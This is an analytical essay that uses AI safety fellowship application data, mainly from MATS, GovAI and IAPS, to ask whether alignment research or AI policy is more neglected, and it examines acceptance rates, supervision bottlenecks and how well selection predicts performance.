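# Hiring and application data as evidence on neglect in alignment research and AI policy

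## What hiring data could reveal about a neglected field

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, and much of it falls into two areas. Technical alignment research is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. AI policy, which many writers call AI governance, is research, advocacy and government work on the rules and institutions for AI, here mainly those that address catastrophic risk. People deciding where to work or give often want to know which area is more neglected. Nobody can observe neglect directly, so they look at labour market data, such as how many people apply for jobs and which posts stay open for months.

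Alignment research and AI policy share some employers. Technical researchers mostly work as scientists or engineers at the major AI companies, in universities or at independent nonprofits, according to *AI safety technical research*, a career review from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a social purpose. The AI companies employ policy researchers too. Other employers listed in 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* include think tanks such as RAND, nonprofits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for national security risks. A companion guide, *AI policy in the US government*, adds congressional offices, the White House, state legislatures and the contractors that do research for federal agencies. Somebody who tests models for dangerous abilities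 inside a government institute could count in either area, so any comparison depends a little on who classifies the jobs.

Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a paid programme, usually of three to twelve months, in which a newcomer works under a mentor. MATS is the best-known example on the technical side. GovAI runs one for policy research, and the Horizon and TechCongress fellowships lead into American policy work. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, describes fellowships as apparently the default way in for researchers. In late 2025 hiring managers told MATS Research, which runs the MATS programme, that they put most weight on whether someone they trust has already worked with a candidate, and a fellowship gives a mentor months to form a view. Fellowships therefore select people as well as train them, and their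 applicants are the most visible group of people trying to enter the field.

### What one more person or dollar would add

Neglectedness means how little effort a problem receives relative to what people could usefully spend on it. Its use is as a guide to what one more person or dollar would add. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours makes it one of three factors in a product, which in slightly simplified form reads:

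> good done per extra person = (value of solving one per cent of the problem) × (percentage of the problem that one per cent more resources would solve) × (percentage by which one person enlarges the resources)

Neglectedness is the last factor. One recruit enlarges a field of ten people by a tenth and a field of a thousand by a thousandth. The formula assumes diminishing returns, because people take the best opportunities early and leave harder ones for later arrivals. In *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, 80,000 Hours considers a logarithmic curve the most plausible shape for these returns. If *R* people together produce a benefit of *k* log *R*, one more person adds about *k*/*R*, so a newcomer to a field with ten times the people adds roughly a tenth as much.

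80,000 Hours qualifies this, noting that returns may increase for a while when very few people work on an issue, and that a neglected field is promising only if others stay away for bad reasons. For instance, few scientists work directly on the causes of ageing, partly because many think the problem is too hard.

The marginal value, meaning the effect of the next contribution, is what matters for a decision, and it can be far from the average. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* gives an invented case in which a thousand people have each produced ten units of value and the next person would produce five. The average would still be almost exactly ten after that person joined, but the relevant number for deciding whether to join is five.

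Many arguments about AI safety concern the average value of each researcher's work or the total number of researchers needed. A field can have an enormous total need for people and still have almost no marginal need for a given kind of person at a given time. For example, alignment work may have been worth a great deal per researcher, and the world may need to employ many times more of them, yet one more applicant with a good degree and no research record might change nothing this year.

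The phrase "a given kind of person" points to a weakness in the formula, which doesn't distinguish between kinds of people. Dollars are interchangeable, but an extra person might be a new graduate or someone who has managed a research team for ten years.

### What a field can run short of

An area or role is saturated when one more person of the usual kind would add little. A field is talent-constrained when it lacks suitable people, so more money alone would get little extra work done. It is funding-constrained when suitable people are available but there isn't enough money to pay them.

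80,000 Hours promoted the contrast between talent gaps and funding gaps in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). It has since added a notice to that article saying that the term caused confusion and that it is more useful to name the specific skills a problem needs. In *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, it offers a narrower test, under which an employer is talent-constrained when a person who could take a reasonably important job there would typically help it more by taking the job than by earning money elsewhere and donating it.

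80,000 Hours itself points out that the test has an odd consequence. Good candidates for community organiser mostly couldn't earn as much in business as good candidates for chief operating officer, so they would have less to donate. For that reason alone, an employer looking for an organiser can count as more talent-constrained than one looking for a chief operating officer.

*Talent vs funding constraints*, an entry in an online wiki on effective altruism, places organisations on a spectrum from talent-constrained to funding-constrained. 80,000 Hours goes further, surely rightly, and argues that an organisation can lack both money and a rare skill, or lack neither and still be unable to grow because its managers are stretched. In the last case, the organisation is short of absorptive capacity, which for a field means the number of newcomers it can train, supervise and employ in a given period.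 A field with too few supervisors looks talent-constrained to a director trying to hire one, but saturated to a graduate trying to get in.

### From queues and empty posts to neglect

Competition for positions is weak evidence of how neglected a field is, unless some fairly strong assumptions hold. People still infer saturation from many applicants and neglect from empty posts. In its guide to the US government, 80,000 Hours recommends work at state level partly because the roles are "less competitive and the field is less saturated". *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* says that technical alignment research and governance have both become increasingly competitive and, in the same sentence, predicts that the bottlenecks will lie elsewhere. Both conclusions may well be correct.

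Inferring neglect from hiring data would work fairly well for warehouse work, because one worker can replace another, employers raise pay when they run short of workers, and a company opens a post when it expects the work to earn more than it costs. AI safety differs on all three points.

80,000 Hours argues that problem areas usually lack particular skills, such as the ability to set a research agenda or run a small nonprofit, rather than talent in general. Posts that require a narrower profile are harder to fill, so an empty post can be evidence that most people could not easily contribute, though a hopeful applicant would read it in nearly the opposite way. Economists call the general problem mismatch, where the vacancies are in one occupation and the job seekers in another. *Mismatch unemployment*, a study of US vacancies and job seekers, attributes only a minority of a rise in unemployment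 to mismatch across industries and occupations, and finds that occupational mismatch had grown especially severe for college graduates.

The inference also depends on pay adjusting to supply and demand. If employers keep raising an offer and still nobody suitable accepts, the vacancy is good evidence of scarcity. If they never raise it, the vacancy may only mean that the offer is too low, and a long queue of applicants may only mean that a stipend is generous or a programme prestigious. Economists who test claims of a shortage therefore look at what has happened to pay. Nonprofits, however, have reasons not to adjust it. Many of the people they want to hire care about other things, and a rise for one recruit tends to become a rise for everybody. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. The hire costs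 the organisation 2.1 of the old salaries, of which 1.1 goes to the recruit and 1 to rises for the other ten.

Even if pay were perfectly flexible, some posts would stay empty and some applicants would stay out of work. Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides won the Nobel memorial prize in economics for explaining why. Employers and workers need time and resources to find each other, so vacancies and unemployment exist side by side, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2010* (2010). Some unfilled posts and disappointed applicants are therefore normal in a labour market, and only an unusual number needs a special explanation.

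The easiest assumption to miss is that vacancies reflect what is worth doing. A vacancy appears only when someone has the money, the plan and the authority to hire, so unfunded work produces none, however useful it would be. MATS Research found that AI companies fill the jobs that build safety methods into their products largely from their existing engineers, so much of this hiring does not appear on the open market. It also found that some larger organisations had room to grow but could not open posts because of internal limits on headcount. Vacancies probably also overstate the need for some work, since a company may advertise a safety post because a product needs it, in which case the vacancy reflects commercial demand.

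### How a queue and a shortage arise together

A small invented example shows how far the inference can go wrong. Imagine a field with fifty senior researchers, each of whom can properly supervise two newcomers. Funders have set aside enough money to pay 120 newcomers. The number of people who get in is the smallest of three quantities:

> newcomers = min(applicants, 2 × senior researchers, newcomers the budget can pay)

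Suppose a field has funding for 120 newcomers and fifty senior researchers who can each supervise two, which gives it 100 places. If 500 people apply, the acceptance rate (places divided by applications) is 20%. If 5,000 apply, it is 2%, although the field still takes on 100 newcomers. If funders doubled the budget to cover 240 places, there would still be only 100, because nobody would be free to supervise more. Under the original budget, each additional senior researcher would open two places until there were sixty seniors. After that the field would be funding-constrained, even though its queue of applicants would have hardly shortened.

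In this example, the field is nearly saturated for juniors but has plenty of room for people who can supervise. The 5,001st applicant adds almost nothing this year, except that a larger pool may let the selectors choose a slightly better hundred, if they can tell which applicants are better. The problem the field exists to solve might be badly neglected, or most of the useful work on it might already be under way. The acceptance rate, the queue and the empty senior posts are consistent with either.

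The answer for juniors also changes with time, since some of them become seniors. If twenty of the hundred can supervise after a few years, and none of the fifty seniors has left, the field can supervise forty more newcomers, although the original budget would pay only twenty of them. 80,000 Hours cautions that organisations tend to describe their constraints over the next year or so, while someone building a career has to think much further ahead. A junior who adds little this year could still become a supervisor the field needs later, but only if somebody trains them in the meantime.

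Nursing is a real example of the same pattern. American hospitals need more nurses, yet nursing schools turn away qualified applicants, most often because they lack teachers, according to the American Association of Colleges of Nursing's *Nursing Faculty Shortage Fact Sheet*. Anyone who judged the need for nurses by the number of applicants turned away would wrongly conclude that the country had plenty. The association also reports many vacant places in graduate nursing programmes, so a single profession can have both surplus applicants and unfilled places.

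There is decent evidence that technical alignment research resembles the example. MATS Research's interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money for more, and that employers respond by hiring people who need little supervision. These are impressions from interviews, with no count of how many organisations are in that position. MATS raises money for its own programme, so it has an interest in how funders see the field, but since it trains juniors, it has no obvious motive to invent a shortage of senior researchers. It held fewer interviews about AI policy, where places in government offices may be as much of a constraint as supervisors' time, because newcomers learn how institutions work largely by working inside one.

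There are several kinds of evidence on actual hiring in the two areas. Fellowship programmes publish how many people apply and how many they admit, and some track whether former fellows find work in the field. The results of one admissions round give more detail on the quality of applicants. Employers describe which senior posts and generalist roles (operations, programme management, communications and field-building) they struggle to fill. Think tanks, advocacy groups and governments recruit for AI policy under different conditions, and Żurek found very little public information about whom they need. Salaries and stipends show what employers will pay for each kind of person. Funders and their grantees also report whether money or people are harder to find.

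## How many people apply for each fellowship place

Most AI safety fellowships reject well over 90% of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many accept fewer than 3%, which makes them more selective than Ivy League universities. The 3% figure comes from Żurek's own study of acceptance rates, which she had announced but not yet published when she wrote the piece in spring 2026.

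Policy research fellowships have the most applicants per place. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that advises policymakers, chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants in 2025, according to its review of the year (IAPS, 2025). GovAI received 18,000 applications that year, up from 9,700 in 2024, and took 81 people into its three-month fellowship, up from 36, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

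MATS, which is mainly technical, has more places and fewer applicants. For summer 2026 it made 126 offers from a pool of 2,203 applicants, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). A year earlier it had 98 fellows, and MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives 1,454 completed applications for that round.

Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, estimated its acceptance rate at 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* and described it as typically around 3% in a later advertisement. A new fellowship in Cape Town, on cooperation among AI systems and people, took ten fellows in 2026, about 1% of applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. An applicant who writes as yeedrag (2025) gives approximate rates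 for two more programmes, SPAR and ERA, in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*.

Any division into technical and policy programmes is a little arbitrary. The table below mostly follows a grid in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, whose author acknowledges placing the programmes rather loosely. The table lists ERA as mixed because ERA has a governance track, and Pivotal as mixed because Harvard's student listing, *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow* (2025), advertises research on both the safety and the governance of advanced AI.

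| Area | Programme and round | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | MATS, summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 6.7% | Completed applications; fellows who took part |
| Technical | MATS, summer 2026, all tracks | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% | Applicants without duplicates; offers |
| Technical | MATS, summer 2026, Empirical track | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% | Everyone who chose the track; offers |
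| Technical | Cooperative AI Foundation, Cape Town, 2026 | about 1,000 | 10 | about 1% | Total inferred from the rate |
| Technical | SPAR, autumn 2025 | rate only | rate only | about 18% | Report by yeedrag |
| Policy | IAPS, 2025 | over 5,600 | 29 | 0.5% | Applicants; fellows |
| Policy | GovAI, 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.4% | Year's applications; seasonal fellows |
| Policy | GovAI, 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.5% | Year's applications; seasonal fellows |
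| Policy | MATS, summer 2026, Policy & Strategy track | 445 | 17 | 3.8% | Everyone who chose the track; offers |
| Mixed | MATS, summer 2026, Technical Governance track | 373 | 20 | 5.4% | Everyone who chose the track; offers |
| Mixed | Pivotal, recent rounds | rate only | rate only | about 3% | Pivotal's own estimate |
| Mixed | ERA, winter 2026 | rate only | rate only | about 1% | Report by yeedrag |

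The GovAI rows need some caution because GovAI does not split its application totals by programme. The totals appear in a passage about the seasonal fellowship, but they may include applicants for its year-long posts or part-time course. The same document also gives two counts of fellows, 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the later chapter. Neither problem moves the rate far from half a per cent.

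The MATS tracks offer a better comparison between policy and technical research than the full table, because everyone applied to the same programme in the same round. The Policy & Strategy track accepted 3.8% of applicants and the Empirical track 6.4%, a much smaller gap than in the table, where policy looks about ten times as hard to enter. The true policy rate may be lower than 3.8%, because applicants could choose several tracks, and someone who chose both and got an offer from an empirical researcher counts in both rows. Still, a good part of the tenfold difference probably comes from how GovAI and IAPS recruit and whom they attract. A policy programme can appeal to graduates in law, economics and politics who would not apply to a programme with a coding test.

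### Two acceptance rates for one round

MATS accepted 4.3% of its applicants in summer 2025, or 6.7%, depending on who counts as an applicant. The lower figure uses everyone who entered the first stage. The higher one uses only completed applications:

> 98 fellows ÷ 1,454 completed applications = 6.7%

The 4.3% rate implies that about 2,280 people entered the first stage (98 ÷ 0.043). Roughly 830 of them, more than a third, did not complete the later stages. Comparing one programme's rate among first-stage applicants with another's rate among those who completed every stage could make the second rate look about 50% higher, even if the two programmes were equally selective.

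The numerator of an acceptance rate can also change. The summer 2025 figure counts fellows who took part, while the summer 2026 figure counts offers, some of which people decline. MATS had another 63 people on a waiting list that year to fill declined places. At ERA, yeedrag believed that about 20% of applicants reached the second round, 3% reached the final round and 1% received an offer. On those estimates, a candidate in ERA's final interview had about a one in three chance of an offer.

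These differences in definition are too small to explain the policy figures. Even if IAPS had counted first-stage forms, and a third of its applicants had dropped out as at MATS, its acceptance rate among those who finished applying would still be only about 0.8%.

### MATS since 2022

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% of first-stage applicants in summer 2025. Starting from 2022 exaggerates the trend somewhat, because few people had heard of the programme then and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

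Later counts show a steadier rise. MATS received 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 878 for the following winter, 1,454 for summer 2025, 1,296 for winter 2026 and 2,210 for summer 2026. (The last total includes seven duplicates, which MATS (2026) removed to reach the 2,203 in the table.) Winter rounds draw fewer people, so it is fairer to compare summers with each other. Summer applications rose by 23% from 2024 to 2025 and by 52% from 2025 to 2026.

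Part of that second jump may come from a change in the application process. Until winter 2026, each mentor's group reviewed its own applicants, and yeedrag spent 13 of the 22 hours that the MATS application took on questions from particular groups. In summer 2026, MATS screened everyone centrally first, and only those who passed went on to choose mentors. Many of the 2,210 applicants therefore never had to do the most laborious part, and completing an application probably took less work than it had a year before.

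MATS's acceptance rate has changed less than its number of applications because the program has grown. The rate fell from 6.7% of completed applications in summer 2025 to 5.7% in summer 2026. For the winter round between them, yeedrag had heard a figure of 8%, which would mean about 104 fellows, close to the 98 in the previous round. In 2026 MATS also added an autumn round, going from two rounds a year to three (MATS 2026). Rejected applicants now have more chances to reapply, which the acceptance rate for a single round does not reflect.

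Mentor places at MATS have also become competitive. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% of them for winter 2026. In summer 2025, according to MATS, 115 people applied to mentor and 57 became mentors. This complicates the idea that a lack of supervisors limits the number of newcomers, because more people are willing to supervise than MATS uses. However, MATS may have judged many of them unsuitable, or lacked the money and desks for the fellows they would have supervised.

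### What lengthens a queue

The number of applications can rise even if the number of people who want to enter the field and the number it needs stay the same. If 1,000 people each send one application, spread evenly across ten fellowships with ten places each, every fellowship receives 100 applications and accepts 10%. If each person instead applies to eight of the ten, every fellowship receives 800 and accepts 1.25%. One person in ten gets a place in both cases, but a newcomer reading the programmes' websites would think competition had become eight times as fierce.

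Some people apply to several programmes, so the field's totals can count the same person more than once in both applications and offers. One applicant, yeedrag, applied to seven programmes and spent about 60 hours doing so, including 22 on the MATS application and three and a half on ERA's. Most programmes asked similar questions, so polished answers for MATS could be reused elsewhere, and MATS shared its references and coding test score with Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley. SPAR, ERA and Astra all made yeedrag offers, and yeedrag declined a final interview at another programme after accepting Astra's.

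That is one unusually successful applicant, and the average person surely files fewer than seven applications. But the pools clearly overlap. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which analyses the careers of more than 600 former fellows, found 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and another 13 between GovAI and ERA. Those people got into both programmes, and many more must have applied to both. Selectors know about this duplication, and *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes letters of recommendation between fellowships to reduce the time they spend assessing the same candidates.

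Some people apply in more than one round, so adding up successive rounds overstates how many people are interested. About 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied to it before, according to its *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). Repeat applicants may also inflate the yearly total at GovAI, which ran three rounds in 2025 instead of two. If all GovAI's applications were for the fellowship, the number per round rose 24%, from 4,850 to 6,000, while the yearly total rose 86%.

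#### Cheap applications

The cost of applying matters as much as the number of programmes. Pivotal offers applicants a calculator that treats an application as a bet, and its reasoning comes to this:

> expected gain = chance of success × (stipend and expenses + other benefits − value of the alternative) + value of what one learns − cost of applying

In one of Pivotal's invented examples, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of getting the fellowship. It would be worth £7,500 to her in money and £8,000 in experience, contacts and the good she would do, but she would give up £3,000 from part-time work. Her net gain would be £12,500, and 2% of that is £250. She adds £10 for what she learns and subtracts £80 for four hours of her time, so applying is worth about £180.

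Her break-even chance of getting a place is 0.56%, much lower than 2%, because £70 is 0.56% of £12,500. If the form took two hours, the threshold would fall to 0.24%. It therefore makes sense for people with very poor odds to apply, and a shorter form or a larger stipend will bring in more of them. The field's need for researchers affects this calculation only through the value an applicant puts on doing good. Pivotal has shortened its form after concluding that the time it took was a real burden on applicants. The main part should now take most people under an hour, and the questions for each mentor should take 15 to 30 minutes, whereas some previously took 90.

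A reader who commented on Pivotal's article objected that the calculator makes applying look too attractive. The reader argued that people looking for a way into the field often send as many applications as they have the energy for, so each one takes the place of another, perhaps to something less competitive. The reader also suspected that a few strong candidates each have a good chance and most applicants have almost none.

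If most applicants have little chance of getting in, the acceptance rate is almost useless for estimating any individual's odds. Suppose 100 strong candidates each have a 30% chance and 900 others have none. Thirty people get in, so the acceptance rate is 3%. Another 1,000 hopeless applications would halve the rate to 1.5% without changing anyone's odds.

Language models make applications even easier to write. MATS forbids applicants to use them for writing unless a particular test allows it, but its *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* (2026) found that 772 of 2,104 applicants for summer 2026, or 37%, had at least one answer that detection software rated as almost certainly machine-written. The software flagged 42% to 44% of answers to the Policy & Strategy questions and about 51% for Technical Governance, compared with 33% to 38% for the Empirical track. AI may therefore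 be increasing applications for policy places more than for technical ones.

The evidence for that is weak, though. MATS warns that the detector makes mistakes, especially with people who write in a second language and use AI to edit their own text, and many of those flagged would have applied anyway. Even if all 772 flagged applicants had applied only because of AI, and none of them received an offer, removing them would raise the summer 2026 acceptance rate only from 5.7% to 8.8%.

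#### Wider reach

Programmes also choose how widely to recruit. MATS accepts people of any nationality and level of experience and, subject to screening, lets them apply to as many tracks and mentors as they like. The ten fellows in Cape Town came from eight countries, including Brazil, China and the United States. A programme that recruits worldwide for ten places will reject nearly all applicants, whatever the state of its field.

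Offering remote places can raise or lower the number of applicants per place. It lets people apply who couldn't move to Berkeley or London, but a programme without offices or stipends can also admit more of them. SPAR, which is online and unpaid, had the highest acceptance rate in the table, at about 18%. The lack of pay presumably deters some applicants who need an income. SPAR's higher rate therefore doesn't show that its fellows' research is more neglected than the research at MATS.

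### A 2% rate outside AI

The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026) chose 15 people from nearly 800 applicants, just under 2%, for the first year of its Social Impact Fellowship. The 11-month programme places quantitatively trained graduates in the university's research centres, where they work on subjects such as gun violence, early childhood and the climate. The new programme had no former fellows to recommend it and no record of placing people in jobs.

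The obvious explanation for the roughly 785 rejections is that a well-known university offered a few attractive places to graduates across the country. They aren't evidence that Chicago has enough analysts working on gun violence. The same explanation could apply to any AI safety fellowship with an acceptance rate near 2%. A low rate does show that the programme could fill its places several times over with people who want them, which is useful if the worry is that nobody is interested. It doesn't show how many of those people could do the work.

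### Empty places and the last person admitted

Some programmes with many applicants do not fill all their places. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. She identified 15 to 20 fellowships in AI policy. Most of them had plenty of applications, and at least a few left places empty.

She suggests that the policy programmes may have struggled to find applicants who met their basic requirements. If so, these programmes could have many applicants and still be short of qualified ones. She also worries that selectors miss good candidates, because programmes with thousands of applications can spend little time on each. One person spending ten minutes on each of 5,600 applications would need about 23 working weeks to read them all.

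Multiple applications could also leave places empty. Suppose the ten fellowships in the example, with ten places each, all rank the candidates in the same order. Their first 100 offers would go to little more than a dozen people, who can accept only one place each, so nearly 90 places would need a second round of offers. A programme with a good waiting list can fill its places, but one that makes its offers late may find that its reserve candidates have accepted places elsewhere.

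The explanation matters to someone deciding whether to apply. If a programme leaves places empty because too few applicants are good enough, a candidate who is good enough displaces nobody, and the field gains a researcher it would otherwise lack. An applicant who isn't good enough only gives the reviewers more to read. If the problem is instead how programmes select applicants, the field could gain more from better selectors than from more applicants.

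A member of Pivotal's team, replying to the reader who found fellowships more competitive every year, guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed roughly constant for about two years because places had grown along with interest. Pivotal itself went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The team member thought that the best applicants had probably become more exceptional, but that the standard for the last person admitted had hardly changed.

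This impression comes from a programme that wants people to apply, but the available numbers mostly fit the first half of it. GovAI's applications nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but its places grew faster, so its acceptance rate rose slightly. At MATS, the acceptance rate fell only slightly between the last two summers.

The second half is harder to check, because the standard for admission can rise or fall at a constant acceptance rate if the mix of applicants changes. In four successive MATS rounds, from summer 2024 to winter 2026, mentors gave their fellows average scores of between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, according to MATS. These averages show no sign that having more applicants has led to much better cohorts, but they describe the typical fellow rather than the last one admitted, and mentors may adjust their expectations as fellows improve.

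## What one admissions round shows about the quality of applicants

An acceptance rate doesn't show how many rejected applicants could have done the work. The best evidence on that comes from MATS's summer 2026 round, because counts exist for every stage. Those counts are from a set of 31 analyses of MATS data, dated 10 May 2026 and done to help design the autumn round.

The set is on a website separate from MATS's main one. A method note in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* cites the kind of file programmers write to instruct Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so an AI agent probably did much of the work. The basic counts mostly agree with each other, but the commentary misdescribes several of the tables beside it, so it is safer to rely on the tables where the two differ.

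### From application to offer

In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and ticked the research tracks that interested them. MATS had shortened the form, and most people finished it in one or two hours (MATS, 2026). A language model then removed anyone who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

In the second stage, a language model graded the remaining applicants against written criteria. For the Empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, it combined the grades like this:

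> score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Research experience counted in full if it was directly relevant to the mentors' work and at 60% if it was only distantly related. For the policy and governance tracks, analytical communication replaced technical execution. Roughly the top 600 empirical applicants advanced.

In the third stage, people applied to particular mentors or groups of mentors, which MATS calls streams. Mentors read the applications, often set tests or held interviews, and ranked the people they wanted. The highest-ranked got offers and the others went on a waiting list.

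| Point reached | People | Share of applicants | People per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | 17.5 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 15.8 |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 6.4 |
| Drew some interest from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% | 4.1 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 1.5 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 1 |

The figure of 804 is less certain than the others. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* gives 1,059, apparently because it includes everyone who applied to a stream, and some other analyses also use a broader count.

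### How many applicants were good enough

MATS had 17.5 applicants for each offer, but only 1.5 whom any mentor ranked. Neither figure is a count of qualified people, though the first could be quoted to argue that the field is saturated and the second to argue that it is short of talent.

The first figure is too high as a count of qualified applicants. Applying took an hour or two, and 212 people failed a screen meant to reject only obviously weak applicants. Many of those who passed were still weak. Of the 423 people MATS assessed for policy or governance work, 91 had low grades for research skills, and no mentor ranked any of those 91, according to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*.

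The second figure is too low, because mentors rank only about as many people as they need. All 189 people whom they ranked got either an offer or a place on the waiting list, so the ratio depends entirely on the length of that list:

> (126 offers + 63 on the waiting list) ÷ 126 offers = 1.5

A mentor with one or two places has little reason to rank fifty applicants, and few ranked even fifteen. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* points out that the size of the cohort limits offers but not rankings. Still, MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* lists 25 streams that ranked at least five applicants, and all but one ranked thirteen or fewer. If another thousand excellent researchers had applied, the mentors would have had the same number of places, and the ratio would probably have stayed near 1.5.

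The waiting list does give a minimum for the number of good people without a place. By the time of the analysis, 108 people had accepted offers, and MATS's *Summer 2026* gives a planned cohort of 120. If MATS filled the other twelve places from the waiting list, 51 people whom at least one mentor had ranked were left over. MATS could then have run a programme about 40% larger without going beyond people its mentors had ranked, if it had the money and the mentors had the time. (Some of the 51 may have gone to another fellowship.)

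A more generous measure is the 519 people, about four per offer, in whom a mentor showed some interest, usually by inviting them to a test or an interview. But mentors set tests because they are unsure, and they ended up ranking little more than a third of these people. There were probably between 1.5 and 4 qualified applicants per place, plus any good candidates who never reached a mentor.

### Good applicants below the cut

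Stage 2 removed 1,187 people, more than any other stage, so its mistakes matter a good deal. Those mistakes are partly visible because MATS let some Empirical applicants who had missed the cut reach mentors anyway. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares these applicants with everyone on the Empirical track who reached mentors, 19% of whom were ranked.

Most of the exceptions got through because a language model rated them a good fit for a particular stream. Mentors ranked 13 of these 118 people (11%). Another 14 people had coding test scores in the top tenth, and mentors ranked five of them (36%), but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 61%.

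The last group was trainees of Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models. Nanda ran his own admissions earlier in the winter, and DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) advertised a five-week online trial for about 32 candidates. Twenty-three of his trainees also went through the regular process. Mentors ranked eight of the 14 who failed Stage 2 (57%) and five of the nine who passed (56%). The numbers are tiny, but among people who had already done five weeks of trial research, the central score made no difference to who was ranked.

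Mentors ranked 147 empirical applicants, about 27 of whom had missed the cut and reached mentors by a special route. Another 892 empirical applicants never reached mentors. If mentors had ranked 11% of those too, there would have been 98 more good candidates. That estimate is surely too high, because the language model had picked the 118 as promising and the 892 had lower scores on average. But even a quarter of that rate would mean about 25 more good candidates, or a fifth of a cohort.

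Despite this, the commentary in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends a stricter cut, rejecting roughly the lowest 30% to 40% of the empirical applicants who reached mentors, on the grounds that people with such scores essentially never get ranked. The table beside it contradicts this. Mentors ranked 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% of the people in the four lowest tenths, or 33 of the 130 ranked people in the table. A cut at 40% would therefore have removed about a quarter of the people mentors ranked.

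### Whether policy places are scarcer

| Track ticked | Applicants | Reached mentors | Ranked | Offers | Offers ÷ applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

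MATS's table counts people who ticked several tracks in each of those tracks, and counts any offer they received the same way, whichever stream made it. The offers in the table therefore add up to 186, although MATS made only 126. The counts work out to 26 applicants per offer in Policy & Strategy and 16 in the Empirical track, but the table doesn't show how many places were for policy research.

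Splitting applicants by whether they ticked Policy & Strategy avoids the double counting. Offers went to 17 of the 445 who ticked it (3.8%) and 109 of the 1,758 who did not (6.2%). At the second rate, the policy group would have received about 28 offers, about 11 more than it did. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty.

The result is similar when the group also includes Technical Governance. According to MATS, 584 people ticked at least one of the two tracks. Mentors ranked 39 of them (6.7%), compared with 9.3% of everyone else.

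So people interested in policy probably did have somewhat worse odds, by perhaps a third. That difference is much smaller than the tenfold gap between MATS and the policy fellowships at GovAI and IAPS. It also doesn't split neatly between technical work and policy, since the lowest rate was in Compute Infrastructure, a technical track.

The reason for the remaining gap is unclear, but weak applicants are not the most natural explanation. Policy & Strategy applicants reached mentors more often than Empirical ones (45% against 38%) and fell behind only afterwards. Mentors ranked 15% of the policy applicants who reached them, compared with 23% of the Empirical ones. Among ranked applicants, 57% in policy got offers, compared with 73% in Empirical. A shortage of places with policy mentors would produce this pattern, and MATS decides how many of those mentors to take on. But only 30 policy applicants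 were ranked, so several other explanations would also fit.

### How well applications predict performance

MATS's data suggest that it can predict only roughly which applicants will do well, so a rejection is limited evidence that an applicant was weaker than the people admitted. During the programme, mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The evidence comes from earlier rounds because ratings for summer 2026 did not yet exist when MATS did the analysis.

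MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that the information in applications can account for 8% of the variation in ratings for winter 2024–25, 34% for summer 2025 and 26% for winter 2026. The commentary nevertheless gives the figure as less than 25% throughout.

That conclusion is probably right, although two of the three figures exceed it. The later models seem to use about nine features, such as education, publication record and coding score, to fit the ratings of only 55 to 67 fellows. In a group that small, nine columns of random numbers would explain around 15% of the variation by chance. The standard correction for this reduces the three figures to roughly zero, 23% and 12%.

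If predictions explain a quarter of the variation in actual ratings, the correlation between the two is 0.5. A selector with that much information will choose a much better group than a lottery would, but will still misjudge many individuals, especially near the cutoff, where candidates look alike on paper.

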